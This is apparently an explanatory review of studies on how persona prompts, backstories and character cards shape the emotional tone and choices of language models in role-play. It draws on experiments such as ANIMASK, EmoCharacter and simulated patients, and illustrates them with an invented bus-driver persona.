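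On another test, where models imitated users with specified writing styles, the characters showed 71% to 75% of the specified features with an expanded story, compared with 88% to 89% with only the original description. Tang and Guo suspect that expanding an already detailed description adds invented material that conflicts with it.

Removing the milestones (planned turning points) from MemoryForge lowered most of the role-play scores, especially those for consistency and linguistic habits. Removing the detailed scenes lowered the scores for the character's language, choice of actions and reasons for acting the most. The results show that milestones make the memories more useful for role-play. They don't show how a life with events compares with a life without them, because the version without milestones still had memories.

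None of these scores measures emotion, but the closest is "toxicity control", which rates whether a character stays civil when provoked. It rose slightly when the researchers removed milestones, and on both models, characters with full memories scored lower than those with brief descriptions. A fuller backstory might make a character more likely to show irritation. However, on Gemini the expanded story made the character more civil than the brief description did, so a longer backstory doesn't always have this effect.

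*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding an event to a persona. It gave 11 models 100 personas, each with a gender, a region and a short description of behaviour. The models answered a Big Five questionnaire as each persona, were given an event such as marriage, unemployment or chronic illness, reflected on it in the first person, and answered the questionnaire again. Because the persona stayed the same, this isolates the effect of an event much better than swapping one whole prompt for another.

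In follow-up tests, the personality scores changed more than when the personas retook the questionnaire, and the change lasted through three turns of unrelated conversation. But it depended little on which event was used. Traits that don't typically change in people after an event shifted about as often as traits that do. When a trait changed in the same direction as in people, the change was usually smaller, and the personas differed from one another only a quarter to a third as much as people do.

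If this carries over to backstories, losing a brother would change Denise's personality scores in much the same way as anyone else's. It may not, because bereavement wasn't among the 11 events, and Colin died four years ago, whereas these personas had only just been told their news. Questionnaire answers are also a poor guide to how models write, and the score changes matched the personas' choices in hypothetical situations only to a limited extent, which varied by model.

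### Separating length, feeling and trait words

Replacing "anxious and easily upset" with a life story changes several things at once. The prompt gets longer and uses sentences instead of labels. It also adds events, some of them sad, and drops the trait words. To know why the persona sounds different, a researcher has to vary these one at a time.

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of layout in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They profiled 211 characters using a form with 28 fields, including personality, relationships and motivations, then had a model rewrite each form as continuous prose with the same content. Both versions were about 600 words long. Across five models, layout made no significant difference on PersonaGym. In longer scenes with several characters, it had small effects in two models, in opposite directions.

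If this also holds for emotion, turning a list of facts about Denise into paragraphs won't change the emotions the model expresses much. Any benefit of a backstory would have to come from what it adds, such as new events or a distinctive voice. The experiment didn't test the effect of voice, because its prose profiles were descriptions, not first-person stories.

The content of the profiles mattered far more. Immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower than moral ones on PersonaGym's five-point scale, and the gap persisted in the longer scenes. Rewriting a moral character as an immoral one lowered the score sharply, while changing only the motivations, or only the goal or morality field, had about half the effect. Changing personality traits such as extraversion lowered scores much less. A model may therefore play an irritable Denise convincingly but struggle to play one who wants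 to hurt someone.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In the longer scenes, OLMo 3.1 32B's gap between moral and immoral characters grew from 4.53 points to 7.63 after DPO training on preferred replies. The immoral characters' faithfulness to their profiles fell by almost half. Grief isn't immoral, so this training may not weaken Denise's sadness in the same way. But a backstory that gives her a reason for cruelty might lose much of its effect, even if a plain instruction to be irritable works.

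The closest existing tests of each part of a backstory measure different outcomes:

| What varied | Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Length and consistency of the story | Kang and colleagues | Survey answers |
| Form or continuous prose | Jun and colleagues | Role-play quality |
| Positive or negative facts | Jun and Lee | Consistency and coherence |
| Milestones and types of memory | Tang and Guo | Role-play quality |
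| One added life event | Wang and colleagues | Personality questionnaire |

None of these studies isolates the emotional content of a backstory by changing a sad event to a neutral one, keeping the length, voice and trait words the same, and measuring the emotion in the replies. None of them adds and removes trait words around a fixed life story either. They only partly isolate the effect of length, because a longer story usually also contains more events.

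Studies that do measure emotion tend to leave out the life story. For example, *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents* (Marigliano, Carragher and Carley, 2026) built 537 personas from demographics, Big Five traits, moral values and political views. It compared their emotional reactions to news events with those of Facebook users and found that the personas expressed too little anger. The study doesn't show whether a history of being wronged would have made them angrier.

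The reruns by Zhang and colleagues keep a character's memories, so they can show what the personality description adds to those events. Showing what the backstory adds would take the reverse experiment, which would keep the description "anxious and easily upset" and delete the memories, including those involving Colin.

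## What changes when a persona is removed from the same story or conversation?

Rerunning a single turn without the character description shows how much the description contributes to that turn. In ANIMASK, Zhang and colleagues did this for 3,846 decisions by fictional characters. Without the description, the model still chose an action that suited the character about three-quarters of the time. For each decision, they scored how forcefully the character acted, but they rated emotional tone only for whole stories. Smaller studies of advice and emotional support are closer to ordinary chat, but none removes a backstory.

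### Forty unfinished stories

Zhang and colleagues used 20 English short stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts, after checking that the models hadn't memorised any of them. They stopped each story roughly 50% to 70% of the way through. One language model turned the text up to that point into a setting and a cast, and another played the main characters from there, with nobody directing the plot. The researchers compared the result with the author's own continuation, which they withheld from the characters.

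Each main character has a card. The card for Sela, a shopkeeper's daughter in a town running out of water, describes her traits, values, way of speaking, relationships and secrets. It lists turning points in her life and gives her memories in the first person. A section on emotionally sensitive topics lists avoidable suffering as something that makes her urgent, frustrated and distressed. She also has a long-term motivation and a current goal, which the model can revise during the story. Denise's developer would have to combine the trait instruction, the backstory and a direct emotion instruction to write a prompt this full.

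Six models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus) each played all 40 stories. An LLM judge searched the 240 replays for decisions with consequences, such as whether to forgive someone or reveal a secret. For each decision, software rebuilt the prompt, replaced the character's profile with "You are a character in this story." and had the same model act again. The character kept its name, location, factual memories and the replay's events so far, but lost its relationships and goals as well as its traits.

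### How the card and the model combine

Zhang and colleagues describe each choice as the product of two factors:

> π(a | c, h) ∝ q(a | c, h) × w(a | h)

The left side is the probability that the model chooses action a, given the card c and the history h. The factor q is how strongly the card calls for that action, and w is how readily the model produces it regardless of the card. The symbol ∝ means the products still have to be divided by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

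In an invented example, a colleague asks Denise to swap shifts, which is what Colin did on the day he died:

| Denise's action | Call of the card (q) | Model's willingness (w) | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 11% |
| Suggests someone else | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 67% |
| Refuses | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 22% |

Without the persona card, Denise refuses in 10% of runs, which reflects only the model's own tendency to write a refusal. The card raises this to just over 20%, which is still low given that refusing best fits her character. If the model's own tendency were zero, no card could make her refuse.

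The formula is a way to interpret the results, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate q or w. It might also apply to emotion. If so, a model that tends to avoid writing despair would give a despairing character a milder tone than her card calls for, even if it interpreted the card perfectly.

What they did measure was the strength of each action, using five labels:

- **Yield:** give way or drop a claim.
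- **Hold:** wait, watch or avoid acting.
- **Press:** pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating.
- **Oppose:** openly refuse, challenge or accuse someone.
- **Cross:** use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule.

The judge read the card and the situation, without seeing what the character did, and named the label that suited the character best. It could add one neighbouring label if the card clearly supported it. Two measures follow from this:

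> adherence = share of decisions where the character's action has a suitable label
>
> efficacy = share of decisions where the action has a suitable label and the action without the card has a different one

Adherence can be high while efficacy is low, because a model may act in character without needing the card.

### A refusal at the manor

In one of the English stories, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job at Lady Isolde's manor and want their payment and a way out. In the thirteenth round of GPT-5.5's replay, Isolde orders Caspar to wait in the foyer and Nell in the morning room.

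Caspar's card puts solidarity with a companion in danger above his own comfort, so the judge named "oppose" as the only suitable label. With the card, Caspar refused to leave Nell, and the judge labelled this "oppose". Without the card, he walked towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, and the judge labelled this "press". The decision therefore counts towards both adherence and efficacy. If Caspar had also refused without the card, it would have counted only towards adherence.

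The labels are debatable. Walking off as ordered looks a lot like yielding, and the judge is told to check for giving way before it checks for pressing on. The choice between those two labels makes no difference here, since neither is "oppose". The three authors also labelled a sample of actions by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another at 0.51 for actions with the card and 0.43 for those without it. The judge agreed with their majority label more closely, at 0.71 and 0.66.

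More importantly for emotion, the label leaves out most of Caspar's tone. He refuses with dry contempt, thinking of the man blocking his way as "a thin door in a thinner waistcoat". If the version without a card had refused in tears, its label would also have been "oppose", and the card would have seemed to make no difference. Efficacy can therefore miss large changes in expressed emotion.

### How often the card changed the action

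The main analysis covers 2,824 of the decisions. It excludes characters whose answers in mid-story interviews no longer matched their cards well enough.

| Model | Action without the card suited the character | Adherence | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74% | 0.86 | 0.18 |
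| Kimi K2.6 | 72% | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 74% | 0.84 | 0.16 |

Gemini's efficacy is low for two reasons. Its actions without the card already suited the characters more often than the other models' did, so the card had less to change. When they didn't suit the character, adding the card led to a suitable action only 36% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the other models.

The character card made the most difference to forceful actions. When the card called for open opposition, characters opposed someone in 85% of cases with the card and 70% without it. For crossing a line, the figures were 80% and 66%. For holding back, they were 69% and 66%, so the models held back about as often without being told that the character was cautious. If emotion follows the same pattern, removing the persona would change a furious character much more than a patient one.

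These efficacy figures are best read as minimums, because the frozen history still reflects the card's influence. Zhang and colleagues show that, under two assumptions, the true share of decisions the card changed lies between efficacy and adherence. For DeepSeek, that range is 18% to 86%.

One assumption is that rerunning a decision gives the same label whenever the card made no difference. Random variation between runs will still change some labels, which raises efficacy. Zhang and colleagues expect the broad labels to absorb most of this noise. Rerunning some decisions with the card still in place would show whether they do. The judge may also exaggerate the effect. In a sample chosen to include many cases where the card and model disagreed, efficacy was 0.25 with the judge's labels and 0.18 with human labels.

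### Knowing the part without playing it

Characters answered interview questions about their knowledge, relationships and traits at five points in each replay. Caspar, for example, had to say what he would do if Nell were in danger and he could escape alone. Average scores for matching the card ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100, and the typical character's score didn't fall as the story went on. When GPT-5.5 played whole stories without cards, trait scores fell by 13 points from the first interview to the last.

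A character could score well in interviews even when the card wasn't influencing its choices. Isolde's card places her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and in Claude's replay she scored 100 for traits at every interview. Yet at one point where the card called for force, she made a more cautious choice, just as the model did without the card. Across 546 combinations of character and model, the correlation between trait scores and efficacy was between −0.22 and +0.09, depending on the model. Asking Denise whether she still misses Colin would therefore be a poor test of whether his death affects how she talks about anything else.

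### Darker than the authors' endings

Zhang and colleagues come closest to measuring emotion with two seven-point scales for the story as a whole. One rates mood from very dark to very bright, and the other rates relationship warmth from openly hostile to warm. The judge rated each replay and each author's version at five points in the story. Its ratings agreed with the three human annotators' ratings better than the annotators agreed with one another.

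With personas, the replays of all six models ended darker and colder than the authors' versions. The table gives the range of average differences across the models at the last of the five points:

| Scale | English short stories | Chinese scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | −0.8 to −1.1 | −2.7 to −3.4 |
| Relationship warmth | −0.7 to −1.4 | −3.3 to −4.2 |

The characters' average mood stayed nearly level in the replays, changing by between −0.28 and +0.12 from the first point to the last, while it rose by 1.52 in the original stories. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original she accepts, and two years later she is engaged. In all six replays she neither accepts nor refuses. Much of the gap in mood probably comes from the replays'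 lack of happy endings, which would also explain why the gap is largest for the Chinese scripts, whose originals end warmly.

The instructions for playing a character may have encouraged the stalling. They allowed caution, hesitation and waiting if these suited the character, and prohibited adding drama for its own sake. They also called for the model to act like a "realistic, emotionally rich person". These instructions remained when the card was removed, so even the baseline included a request for emotion.

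Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 replay all 40 stories with no persona cards from the start. Averaged over the five measurement points, these replays were 0.57 points darker and 0.63 points colder than the authors' versions. The ranges in the table aren't comparable because they cover only the last measurement point. A story-by-story comparison with GPT-5.5's replays that used personas is more informative. Removing the personas made no measurable difference to mood or warmth, but the plots became 0.49 points quieter and the central conflicts ended up 0.57 points further from a resolution.

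On this evidence, the cards did more to keep the plot moving than to set its emotional tone. But effects on tone could cancel out in the average, because a gloomy character's card might make one story darker while a warm character's card makes another brighter. The scales also rate the whole story, so a character could speak more tenderly without making the story as a whole less bleak. Only one model played whole stories without personas, and it replayed each story only once.

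Removing the card also did not remove everything emotional about a character. Sela recalls, for example, that she "screamed with happiness" when she understood a magical cup and "felt bitterly disappointed" when the magic later failed. The software probably kept these among her factual memories, so a Sela without her personality could still sound bitter. Zhang and colleagues did not try any other way of separating facts from personality.

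### No persona, a prompt or a psychological model

Lan (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Interaction*, compared a persona prompt with no persona and with a more elaborate system called the Psychological Modeling Module. The module stores a character's personality and mood as numbers and uses them to help choose an action. A language model then puts the decision into words.

A DeepSeek model answered 16 social dilemmas, such as how to divide a bonus between two teams. The persona prompts and the module each used four personalities, combining high or low agreeableness with high or low conscientiousness, so each method produced 64 replies, compared with 16 without a persona. Average quality scores were almost identical, at 9.00 out of 9 for the persona prompts, 8.95 for the module and 8.88 for no persona.

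Lan didn't measure emotion in this comparison, and the unequal samples would have made an emotional difference hard to interpret. The baseline had only one reply per dilemma, while the other conditions had four, so it can't be used to estimate how much the model's tone varies by chance. The module's final replies were also much shorter, averaging about 800 characters, compared with 2,500 for persona prompts and 2,190 for no persona. Differences that large could distort many measures of emotion.

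The personalities had little visible effect. Lan coded whether each reply showed agreeable or conscientious behaviour, and the average was 0.75 for every personality under both methods. Most of the dilemmas seem to have had an obviously sensible answer that any of the characters would give, so they were a poor test of the effect of removing a persona.

A separate experiment did vary mood, by assigning the module a positive, neutral or negative state before presenting everyday problems such as a friend who keeps arriving late. In 119 of 130 complete runs, the assignment failed and the module still used its default mood at the first stage. By the last stage, average valence was slightly higher for characters assigned a negative mood (0.075) than for those assigned a positive one (0.033).

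The experiment produced 35 complete sets of three replies, one for each assigned mood. The replies differed noticeably in 21 sets, but the tone changed in the assigned direction in only four. Many of the differences may therefore be variation between runs. Someone who checked only whether the replies differed could have mistaken this variation for an effect of mood.

The last experiment followed simulated characters through 12 events, including four sudden setbacks, each followed by better news. After a setback, valence dropped to about −0.9 for every kind of character. It then regained 72% to 73% of the loss under three versions of the module, but only 41% under an ordinary persona prompt with a memory of the conversation. The characters with persona prompts also started with lower valence, at −0.33 instead of about +0.04. They chose self-protective detachment in all 48 events, even when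 they were meant to be agreeable.

That could mean a persona prompt and a memory of bad events keep a character's mood low. But these valence figures are computed states, not ratings of what the characters wrote. The experiment also had no condition without a persona, so the slow recovery could come from the memory, the language model or the valence calculation.

### When the personality belongs to the user

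In emotional support, a developer can also tell the assistant about the user's personality. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Personas to Talks*, gave three models real support conversations and had them write a follow-up conversation that takes place three days later. The models wrote each follow-up twice, once with scores for the help-seeker's personality and communication style and once without. The prompt told the model to use the scores to guide the supporter's replies.

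The supporter's behaviour changed in two of the three models. The table shows the share of support strategies of each kind, without and then with the scores:

| Strategy | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | 16.5% → 27.2% | 27.3% → 33.1% | 12.3% → 12.7% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 21.1% → 29.7% | 17.4% → 19.3% | 18.9% → 21.4% |
| Reflecting the seeker's feelings | 11.3% → 11.8% | 18.2% → 21.2% | 18.1% → 18.4% |
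| Sharing similar experiences | 10.6% → 2.6% | 14.0% → 2.2% | 9.9% → 7.7% |

GPT-4o mini and Claude asked more questions and gave more reassurance with the scores than without them. Llama's strategies changed in the same directions, but by much less.

The fall in shared experiences may matter more for expressed emotion, because a supporter who says "I felt stressed too" expresses its own emotion and one who asks a question may not. Most of the emotion in Denise's reply about the promotion comes from the experience she shares, the holiday she and her brother never booked. A prompt that draws the model's attention to the user's personality could make her both more attentive and less emotional. Wu and colleagues counted strategies and did not score emotion, so this is a guess.

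Readers had little preference between the two versions. Ten students compared 50 pairs of conversations. Overall, they preferred the version with the scores in 39% of comparisons and the version without them in 34%, and the rest were ties. When they judged which version comforted the seeker better, the figures were 38% and 34%. Wu and colleagues conclude that personality information improved the conversations, but margins of four or five points on 50 pairs are weak support for that.

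Another problem with the comparison is that one model wrote both sides of the conversation, so adding the scores could change the seeker's lines as well as the supporter's. In their example, both versions begin with a lonely student who has finally called her parents. In one, the supporter asks how she is feeling now, and she talks about her roommate's boyfriend. In the other, the supporter praises the call, and she talks about seeing other people together online.

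In another test, Wu and colleagues gave 1,000 personas to simulated seekers, the characters in distress, then had a model infer each seeker's personality from the finished conversation. The seekers came across as more emotional and less extraverted than their original descriptions, probably because they were talking about a problem. When the researchers left out the personas, the inferred personalities were much more alike. The situation seems to have shifted the seekers' apparent personalities in a common direction, while the personas kept them different from one another, an effect that an average alone would not show.

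Devdas, Duojie and colleagues (2026), in *Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Emotional Support*, built a system that estimated the user's Big Five personality traits after each message and added instructions on how the assistant should respond. The instructions drew on the Zurich Model, a theory of people's needs for security, stimulation and closeness. The comparison assistant had a fixed prompt to be supportive, so it wasn't a minimally prompted baseline.

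GPT-4 played the users and two assistants, an adaptive one instructed to meet the user's personality-related needs and one without those instructions. Each user had all five personality traits at one extreme or all five at the other. An LLM judge rated 60 replies from each assistant and found that the adaptive assistant met those needs in every reply, while the other did so in only 8.3%. Since only one assistant was instructed to meet them, the gap mostly confirms that the system followed its instructions.

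Both assistants scored 2 out of 2 for emotional tone on every reply. Devdas and colleagues take this to mean that adapting to the user doesn't harm the tone. But the scores are weak evidence that the tone stayed the same. The judge checked only whether each reply was suitably warm, empathetic and non-judgemental, so a cheerful reply and a sorrowful one could both get full marks.

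## Do characters show the emotions that people would show?

A persona can change a model's tone a lot and still get the emotion wrong. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are sad without a persona and 60% are sad with Denise's backstory. Among real bus drivers who lost a brother four years ago, the figure might be 25%. In this invented example, the backstory has a large effect, but it takes the model from 15 percentage points below the human figure to 35 points above it:

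> effect = persona − baseline = 60 − 10 = +50
>
> error = persona − human = 60 − 25 = +35

Studies that compare models' replies with people's replies, or at least with lines that people wrote, find errors in both directions. Models playing medical patients sound too distressed, while models playing sitcom characters or anxious people often sound too pleasant. Someone who measured only how much a backstory changed the emotions a model expressed would miss these errors and call the backstory a success.

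### *Friends* without the bad moods

*EmoCharacter* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines emotional fidelity as how well a role-playing model reproduces its character's emotional dynamics. The study used the six main characters of the sitcom *Friends* because earlier researchers had labelled each line of the script by hand as joy, surprise, anger, disgust, fear, sadness or neutral.

In each test, the model reads part of a scene and writes the character's next line. The single-turn dataset has 6,510 exchanges in which the character speaks, someone answers and the character replies. The multi-turn dataset has 1,391 test points from two-person conversations, which average about seven lines. Feng and colleagues tested seven models on 10% of the single-turn set and half of the multi-turn set. Each model had either no information about the character or one of two role prompts, RoleLLM and Chat-Haruhi,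 which give a name and a short description. The model also chose one of the seven labels for its own emotion before, while or after writing the line. The main results use whichever of the three timings worked best.

Three of the six metrics measure emotional consistency, which is how well the model's emotion matches the script's. The strict version counts only exact matches, using weighted F1. The lenient version also counts any emotion from the same broad group, such as anger for sadness. The main version gives partial credit for similar emotions:

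> similarity(i, j) = e^(−2 × distance(i, j)) / Σₖ e^(−2 × distance(i, k))

Here i is the script's emotion, j is the model's, and k runs through the six emotions other than i. The distances are calculated from each emotion's valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control someone feels). If the script has joy and the model answers with surprise, the answer counts as about 0.43 of a match. Neutral counts as 0.23 and sadness as 0.05.

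A fourth metric shows where the main score falls between the strict and lenient ones. The fifth compares how often a character moves from one emotion to another between lines, such as from anger to neutral. The sixth compares how much the characters differ from one another with how much they differ in the script. It is negative if the model makes them too alike and positive if it makes them too different.

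The table gives the main consistency score, where 1 is a perfect match. Feng and colleagues left out Westlake's multi-turn results because the model often strayed from the task.

| Model | Single-turn: no role | RoleLLM | Chat-Haruhi | Multi-turn: no role | RoleLLM | Chat-Haruhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.484 | 0.422 | 0.423 | 0.467 | 0.419 | 0.433 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.439 | 0.397 | 0.399 | 0.466 | 0.425 | 0.426 |
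| GPT-4o mini | 0.420 | 0.404 | 0.407 | 0.436 | 0.414 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.427 | 0.356 | 0.417 | 0.437 | 0.402 | 0.410 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.423 | 0.408 | 0.414 | 0.436 | 0.382 | 0.430 |
| Doubao-character | 0.430 | 0.409 | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.391 |
| Westlake 7B | 0.471 | 0.433 | 0.429 | – | – | – |

The role prompts lowered the score in all 26 comparisons, even for Doubao and Westlake, which their developers trained for role-play. The models picked up on differences between the characters but exaggerated them. On the single-turn set, GPT-4o's score for differences between characters went from −0.26 without a role (slightly too alike) to +2.80 with RoleLLM (far too different). GPT-3.5's lines became somewhat closer in meaning to the originals, so a role prompt can apparently make a model talk more like a character while giving that character the wrong mood.

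Even without a role, the model was continuing a real *Friends* scene, which made it different from an ordinary default assistant. The character's earlier lines already showed his mood, and a description of him as "affable" and "loyal" could have pulled the model away from it. The result shows that a short description can make the output worse when the model already has good dialogue to follow. It doesn't show that a default assistant sounds more like Joey than a model playing him.

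The scores also depend on the emotion the model chose for itself, which may differ from the one a reader would find in the line. In a small check, three graduate students compared GPT-3.5's lines with the originals and split one point between the two according to which emotion suited the character better. The model's lines received 0.382 without a role, and 0.264 and 0.270 with the two role prompts. The lines written without a role therefore also did better with readers, at least for this model.

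When GPT-3.5 played Joey, it mostly chose neutral, joy and surprise and rarely chose a negative emotion. In the whole single-turn dataset, about 28% of lines are negative. Feng and colleagues suggest that post-training or the flattering descriptions could cause this positive bias. The descriptions can't be the only cause, because some of the bias appeared without any description, which fits the default assistant's generally positive tone.

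Real dialogue helped more than description. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on *Friends* scenes raised its single-turn score with a role prompt from 0.408 to as much as 0.499, higher than any model in the table, but it also made the characters too alike. Adding three rounds of real dialogue to GPT-3.5's RoleLLM prompt raised its score from 0.410 to 0.445. Denise's developer might therefore get a more accurate tone by adding sample conversations to her backstory, if they are written by someone who is good at dialogue.

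### Patients in too much distress

Medical schools use actors to play patients so that students can practise asking questions. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten models play the same patients as the actors in 21 transcripts, all with respiratory complaints. The models replied to the same 1,095 questions and remarks from the clinician as the actors had. A classifier then labelled the emotion in each reply.

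Of the actors' replies, 69.3% were neutral, 13.5% disgusted, 8.5% sad and 2.6% fearful. The models' share of neutral replies was 18.3 percentage points lower, while their shares of disgusted and sad replies were 6.9 and 5.3 points higher. Their share of fearful replies was also 6.9 points higher, which made it more than three times the actors' share.

The sample prompt lists facts such as a worsening cough, poor sleep and 40 years of smoking, and includes an instruction to keep the language conversational. It has no instruction to express any of this emotion. A model could reasonably infer that such a patient is worried, but the actors playing these patients seldom sounded worried.

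Longer replies are one possible explanation, since they give a patient more room to complain. The table compares reply length with each model's distance from the actors, in percentage points, for six of the ten models:

| Model | Words per reply (actors: 12.9) | Neutral | Disgust | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8 | 22.3 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
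| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.0 | 12.9 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9 | 20.7 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 41.3 | 23.5 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 89.7 | 27.8 | 4.7 | 6.8 | 16.3 |

Reply length may contribute to the differences between models, but it can't explain most of them. Mixtral wrote by far the longest replies and was furthest from the actors. But GPT-4o's replies were slightly shorter than the actors', and its share of neutral replies still differed from theirs by 22 points. Claude Haiku wrote three times as much as GPT-4o and came much closer to the actors.

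The classifier may have exaggerated the gap in disgust. These patients describe coughing up green "gunk", and a classifier could label that as disgust even if the patient says it calmly. A model that described its phlegm more vividly than the actor did would seem more disgusted. The increase in fear is harder to explain this way. The software kept a running summary of each patient, including emotional state, and updated it every four clinician turns. If the summary once described a patient as anxious, later replies could have kept repeating the anxiety.

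Nobody checked the classifier's labels against clinicians' judgements in this study, but *A Voice-Enabled Virtual Patient System for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Experienced clinicians rated its virtual patients' symptoms as slightly but consistently more severe than the patients' profiles specified. The suggested reason is that the model described symptoms more richly than it needed to. Developers could easily miss this kind of error because, according to *EmoPatient* (2026), they rarely make emotional change a main target when designing or evaluating patient simulators.

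### Anxious people who stay calm

In *PsyPlay*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the opposite error in GPT-3.5. They gave characters Big Five traits taken from real people's questionnaires, along with a name, an age and a short life experience that GPT-3.5 had written to fit the traits. Pairs of characters then discussed problems from a collection of posts about stress, such as being belittled by a friend. GPT-3.5, given a separate prompt, judged whether each trait came across, and its judgments matched those of human annotators 88% of the time.

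The table shows how often the judge recognised the intended trait, for GPT-3.5 and for Higgs-Llama-3 70B, a model trained for role-play:

| Trait | GPT-3.5 | Higgs-Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| All positive traits | 91% | 78% |
| All negative traits | 62% | 79% |
| High agreeableness | 94% | 80% |
| Low agreeableness | 46% | 91% |
| Low neuroticism | 86% | 55% |
| High neuroticism | 68% | 96% |

GPT-3.5 was much better at playing kind, calm characters, while Higgs was better at hostile, anxious ones. The *PsyPlay* paper attributes this difference to training GPT-3.5 in positive values, but it overstates the evidence by calling it "unequivocal", because the two models also have different developers, training data and underlying networks. The result may not hold for newer models, since GPT-5.2 came across as extremely neurotic whenever Nagao and colleagues asked it to.

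Nathan, a software developer who is "a bit high in neuroticism", is an example of the failures. In a discussion about supporting survivors of sexual abuse, he talks calmly about safe environments and mutual respect. But GPT-3.5 wrote him a life experience in which he has learned to manage his emotions, so some of his calm may be in character. Anyone might also use careful, supportive language when discussing this topic.

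Newer models still struggle to play unpleasant characters, and sometimes show too much anger. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. LLM judges deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit the character. The average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The models had most trouble portraying deceit and manipulation, and often replaced subtle malice with superficial aggression.

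A manipulator who should be charming would then sound angry, so a model can make a villain behave too well but sound too unpleasant. Yi and colleagues didn't score emotion separately, so we don't know how often this happened. The models in Zhang and colleagues' stories tended to avoid forceful actions, but that is also weak evidence about how angry the characters sounded.

### Friendlier than the survey

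*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants in an earlier study, who had rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The emotions included "engaging" ones such as friendliness and guilt, which connect people, and "disengaging" ones such as pride and anger, which assert the individual.

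European Americans expressed disengaging emotions more strongly than engaging ones, and Latin Americans did the reverse. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups. They especially favoured pleasant ones, such as friendliness and closeness, and most did so more strongly for the European American persona than for the Latin American ones. The models did match people on some broad patterns. For example, five of the six rated negative disengaging emotions, such as anger, above negative engaging ones, such as guilt.

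The models' ratings were also much less varied than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of points on the scale that each group used:

> N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of ratings at point i. If half the ratings are 3 and half are 4, N is 2. If all six points are equally common, N is 6. European Americans had an average N of 4.94, while the models playing them had an average of 2.79. A model could therefore match the average person but never answer like the many people who are far from average.

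Raising the randomness setting did little to fix either problem. Qwen's answers became more varied but matched the human patterns less well. Using English instead of Spanish prompts helped more, bringing the models closer to people for the Mexican and Chilean personas. When the models had to choose between two emotions instead of rating them one at a time, Gemini switched to choosing the disengaging emotions slightly more often for European Americans, but the other five models still chose the engaging ones more often.

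These are ratings of what a person would express, and a model that rates friendliness at 6 won't necessarily write a friendly reply. The personas also contained little more than a cultural identity. The results are better evidence of how models describe people than of how a character with a life history would sound.

### Predicting one person's reaction

Predicting a group's average emotion is easier than predicting a particular person's. For *Persona-E²* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 36 people in China, aged 18 to 25, took personality questionnaires and then read 3,111 news items, social media posts and personal stories. For each text, they chose the emotion they felt from the same seven labels as in *EmoCharacter*. People with similar personalities agreed with one another more than with other participants, although some of the personality groups had only three or four members.

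Five models then predicted how a reader would react. They received either no profile, the reader's Big Five scores, or the scores plus an instruction to think step by step. The test concentrated on texts that divided the personality groups but got fairly consistent reactions within each group, so a profile should have been useful. The table shows how often the model's first choice was right:

| Model | No profile | Big Five scores | Scores and step-by-step reasoning |
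|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 29% | 27% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 22% | 20% | 22% |

A random guess would be right 14% of the time. The scores helped Qwen and slightly helped Gemma, but they didn't help Llama or Ministral. They helped GPT-5.1 only when it reasoned step by step. GPT-5.1's percentages fit a sample of 100 texts (44 news items, 22 posts and 34 stories), so its two-point gain probably comes from just two texts. Even Qwen's eight-point gain could shrink considerably in a larger test.

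The profiles looked more useful when each model had two guesses. GPT-5.1 then improved from 49% to 56% and Gemma from 39% to 48%, while Llama and Ministral got slightly worse. The larger models may use a profile to narrow down the likely emotions without being able to choose between, say, anger and disgust.

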